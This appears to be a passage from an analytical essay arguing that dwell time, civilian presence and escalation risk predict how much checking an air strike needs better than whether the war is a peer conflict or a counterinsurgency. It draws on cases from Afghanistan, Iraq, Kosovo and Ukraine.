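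The staff needed those hours partly because it had to answer a harder question. Six hours of video can show that a man visited three houses without showing who he is. The missed chance to kill Mullah Omar in Kandahar in 2001 illustrates this, although Deptula draws the opposite lesson from it. He had two fighters waiting 20 miles away, and he thinks that bombing the building could have made the war the shortest in American history. Yet the Predator's camera could not have confirmed that Omar had arrived, because by Deptula's account it was not good enough to distinguish one person from another, which is why the Americans could not follow Omar when he left.

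Insurgents also move, and a man on a motorcycle may be in view for less time than a missile launcher. Troops in a firefight need air support within minutes whether they are fighting guerrillas or a regular army. Critics associate counterinsurgency with long vetting, but there was often time for it only when the target was a fixed site such as a compound.

Being able to watch for longer did not reliably protect civilians either. Dorsey and Amaral (2021) cite a finding that American drone strikes in Afghanistan in 2010–11 were ten times more likely to cause civilian casualties than conventional air attacks. Drones can generally stay over a target much longer than jets can, so if watching were enough, they should have harmed civilians less often. Commanders may have used drones for riskier missions, which could explain some of the difference, but the figure is still a good reason to doubt that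 control of the air leads to accurate identification.

Some of the slowness had little to do with checking. Deptula says the coalition fighting Islamic State left the group's oil tankers alone for about 15 months because of a rule against any civilian casualties. Before it finally attacked them, it dropped leaflets telling the drivers to get out. Deptula praises the leaflets and asks why the coalition waited so long to use them. He considers the drivers lawful targets, which many lawyers would dispute, but whether or not they were, the leaflets protected them and took little time, and the coalition could have dropped them much earlier.

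### Four targets in two kinds of war

If the kind of war determined how much checking a strike needed, the same target would need very different checks in a peer war and a counterinsurgency. The table compares four targets. The times are judgements based on the evidence so far, because no armed force has published a standard.

| Target | What the reviewer needs to know | Reasonable check in a peer war | Reasonable check in counterinsurgency |
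|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery piece firing from open country | Whether civilians or friendly troops are near it | Up to 2 minutes | Up to 5 minutes |
| Headquarters in a town | Whether the staff is still there, and who else is | 1–3 hours | 2–12 hours |
| Bridge | Who uses it, and whether friendly forces will need it | A day or more, beforehand | A day or more, beforehand |
| Command site linked to nuclear forces | What else it controls, and how the enemy would interpret an attack | Days, with a decision by the head of government | The same, if the case ever arises |

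An artillery piece reveals its position by firing, and it does more damage the longer a review lasts. Insurgents seldom have heavy guns, but a mortar in a field poses nearly the same problem. A commander might allow a few more minutes for review in a counterinsurgency because, as Pede says, a single civilian death there can threaten relations with the host country. In a peer war with scores of guns firing at once, individual approval may be impractical even at two minutes each. Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* recommends that operators watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong instead of second-guessing individual decisions under fire. That approach suits guns in open country, where a staff can compare many similar strikes and notice if the software starts mistaking tractors for guns. It would suit a headquarters in a town much less well, because the first mistake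 could kill dozens of people.

An army's headquarters is easier to identify than an insurgent leader's house. Tollast and colleagues note that some Russian headquarters use satellite equipment on a recognisable radio band, which might lead a staff to send other sensors for a closer look. The building next door may still be full of civilians. Tollast and colleagues mention that a force could suppress such a headquarters by electronic attack instead of bombing it. Jamming might give reviewers time to find out who else was there, since it would hamper the enemy staff, though it could also prompt that staff to leave. In a counterinsurgency, most of the extra time would go on establishing that the house is a headquarters at all.

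A bridge is a fixed target in both kinds of war, so a commander can do most of the review before the strike. Ukraine began hitting the Antonivskyi Bridge near Kherson with American rockets in July 2022, and it kept attacking the crossing for months while the Russians made repairs and used ferries. A force with that much time can find out when civilians cross and whether its own army will want the bridge later. Even if the plan is to destroy the bridge when an enemy column reaches it, only a final check has to wait until then. In a counterinsurgency, the same review will more often end in a refusal, because the local population depends on the bridge more than the guerrillas, who can usually do without it.

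The main question about attacking the nuclear command site is how the enemy would interpret the attack, and a clear picture of the site would not answer it. Answering it takes specialists and political leaders, and the commander of a rocket battery has neither. Counterinsurgency has almost no equivalent. One exception might be an attack on insurgents sheltering beside a nuclear-armed state's base, and that decision would belong at the highest level for the same reason.

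### What best predicts the right amount of checking

For the artillery piece, changing the kind of war changes the longest reasonable check from two minutes to five. Within a peer war, changing the target from the gun to the bridge changes it from two minutes to a day. An officer could therefore estimate the time available for a check more closely from knowing only that the target was a gun firing in open country than from knowing only that the war was against a peer.

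The four targets differ so much that a wide spread was inevitable. Two real campaigns give a less artificial comparison. In 1998 and 1999 the United States enforced no-fly zones over both northern and southern Iraq, against the same government. Deptula, who commanded the northern operation, let the mission commander in the air authorise attacks, and kept the power to call them off. Once his forces had seen a hostile act, they could hit any part of the Iraqi air defence system, not just the site responsible. In the south, pilots had to ask their commander, who had to ask his headquarters, and the request sometimes went as far as the defence secretary. Deptula says the Iraqis had no surface-to-air missiles left in the north by the spring.

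He is describing his own success, and conditions in the two zones may have differed. But this was a limited operation without the intensity of a peer war, and quick local approval seems to have suited it, probably because of the kind of target. Air defence radars and missile launchers are plainly military, and a battery is easy to identify when it has just fired at an aircraft.

In Kosovo, allied governments kept close control of the target list even though NATO was fighting a state with an army and serious air defences. Lieutenant General Michael Short, who ran the air campaign, complained that France had vetoed groups of targets in Belgrade and Montenegro, which gave Serbian forces a refuge from which they threatened NATO aircrews. William Cohen, the American defense secretary, replied that there would have been no campaign if some allies had insisted on anything but a gradual one, according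 to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The NATO Way of War*. Both could be right, since the vetoes did military harm and the alliance might not have held together without that kind of control.

Dwell time, civilian presence and escalation risk explain these cases better than the kind of war does. Dwell time limits how long reviewers can take, and civilian presence determines how much evidence they need. Escalation risk mostly determines who should decide, because a junior officer who can see a target clearly may not know what that target means to the government in Moscow or Beijing.

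The need to strike quickly can conflict with the need to avoid escalation. China's DF-26 missile can carry a conventional or nuclear warhead, and its mobile launcher may be gone in 20 minutes. That calls for a quick decision, but an attack on the launcher could look like an attempt to disarm China's nuclear forces. No quick check will reveal how Beijing would react, so political leaders have to decide before the war whether commanders may attack such launchers, and in what circumstances.

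The kind of war has some effect of its own. A peer war may leave a force with too few drones and reviewers to check everything it wants to, and the duty to take feasible precautions allows for that. A commander with one drone might reasonably send it over a town and strike a gun in a field without a second look. A counterinsurgency commander with five drones would have no excuse for skipping that second look.

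Peer war also involves a different mix of targets, and this alone could make approval much faster. Suppose a force always spends one minute checking each piece of military equipment in the open, 20 minutes on each doubtful vehicle or building, and three hours on each sensitive site. In a hypothetical peer war, it considers 300 nominations a day, of which 240 are equipment in the open, 50 are doubtful and ten are sensitive. The average check takes about ten minutes, and seven reviewers on eight-hour shifts could do all the work. In a hypothetical counterinsurgency, it considers ten nominations a day, of which two are equipment in the open, four are doubtful and four are sensitive, and the average check takes about 80 minutes. The average check in the peer war takes about an eighth as long, although the force has not relaxed its rule for any kind of target.
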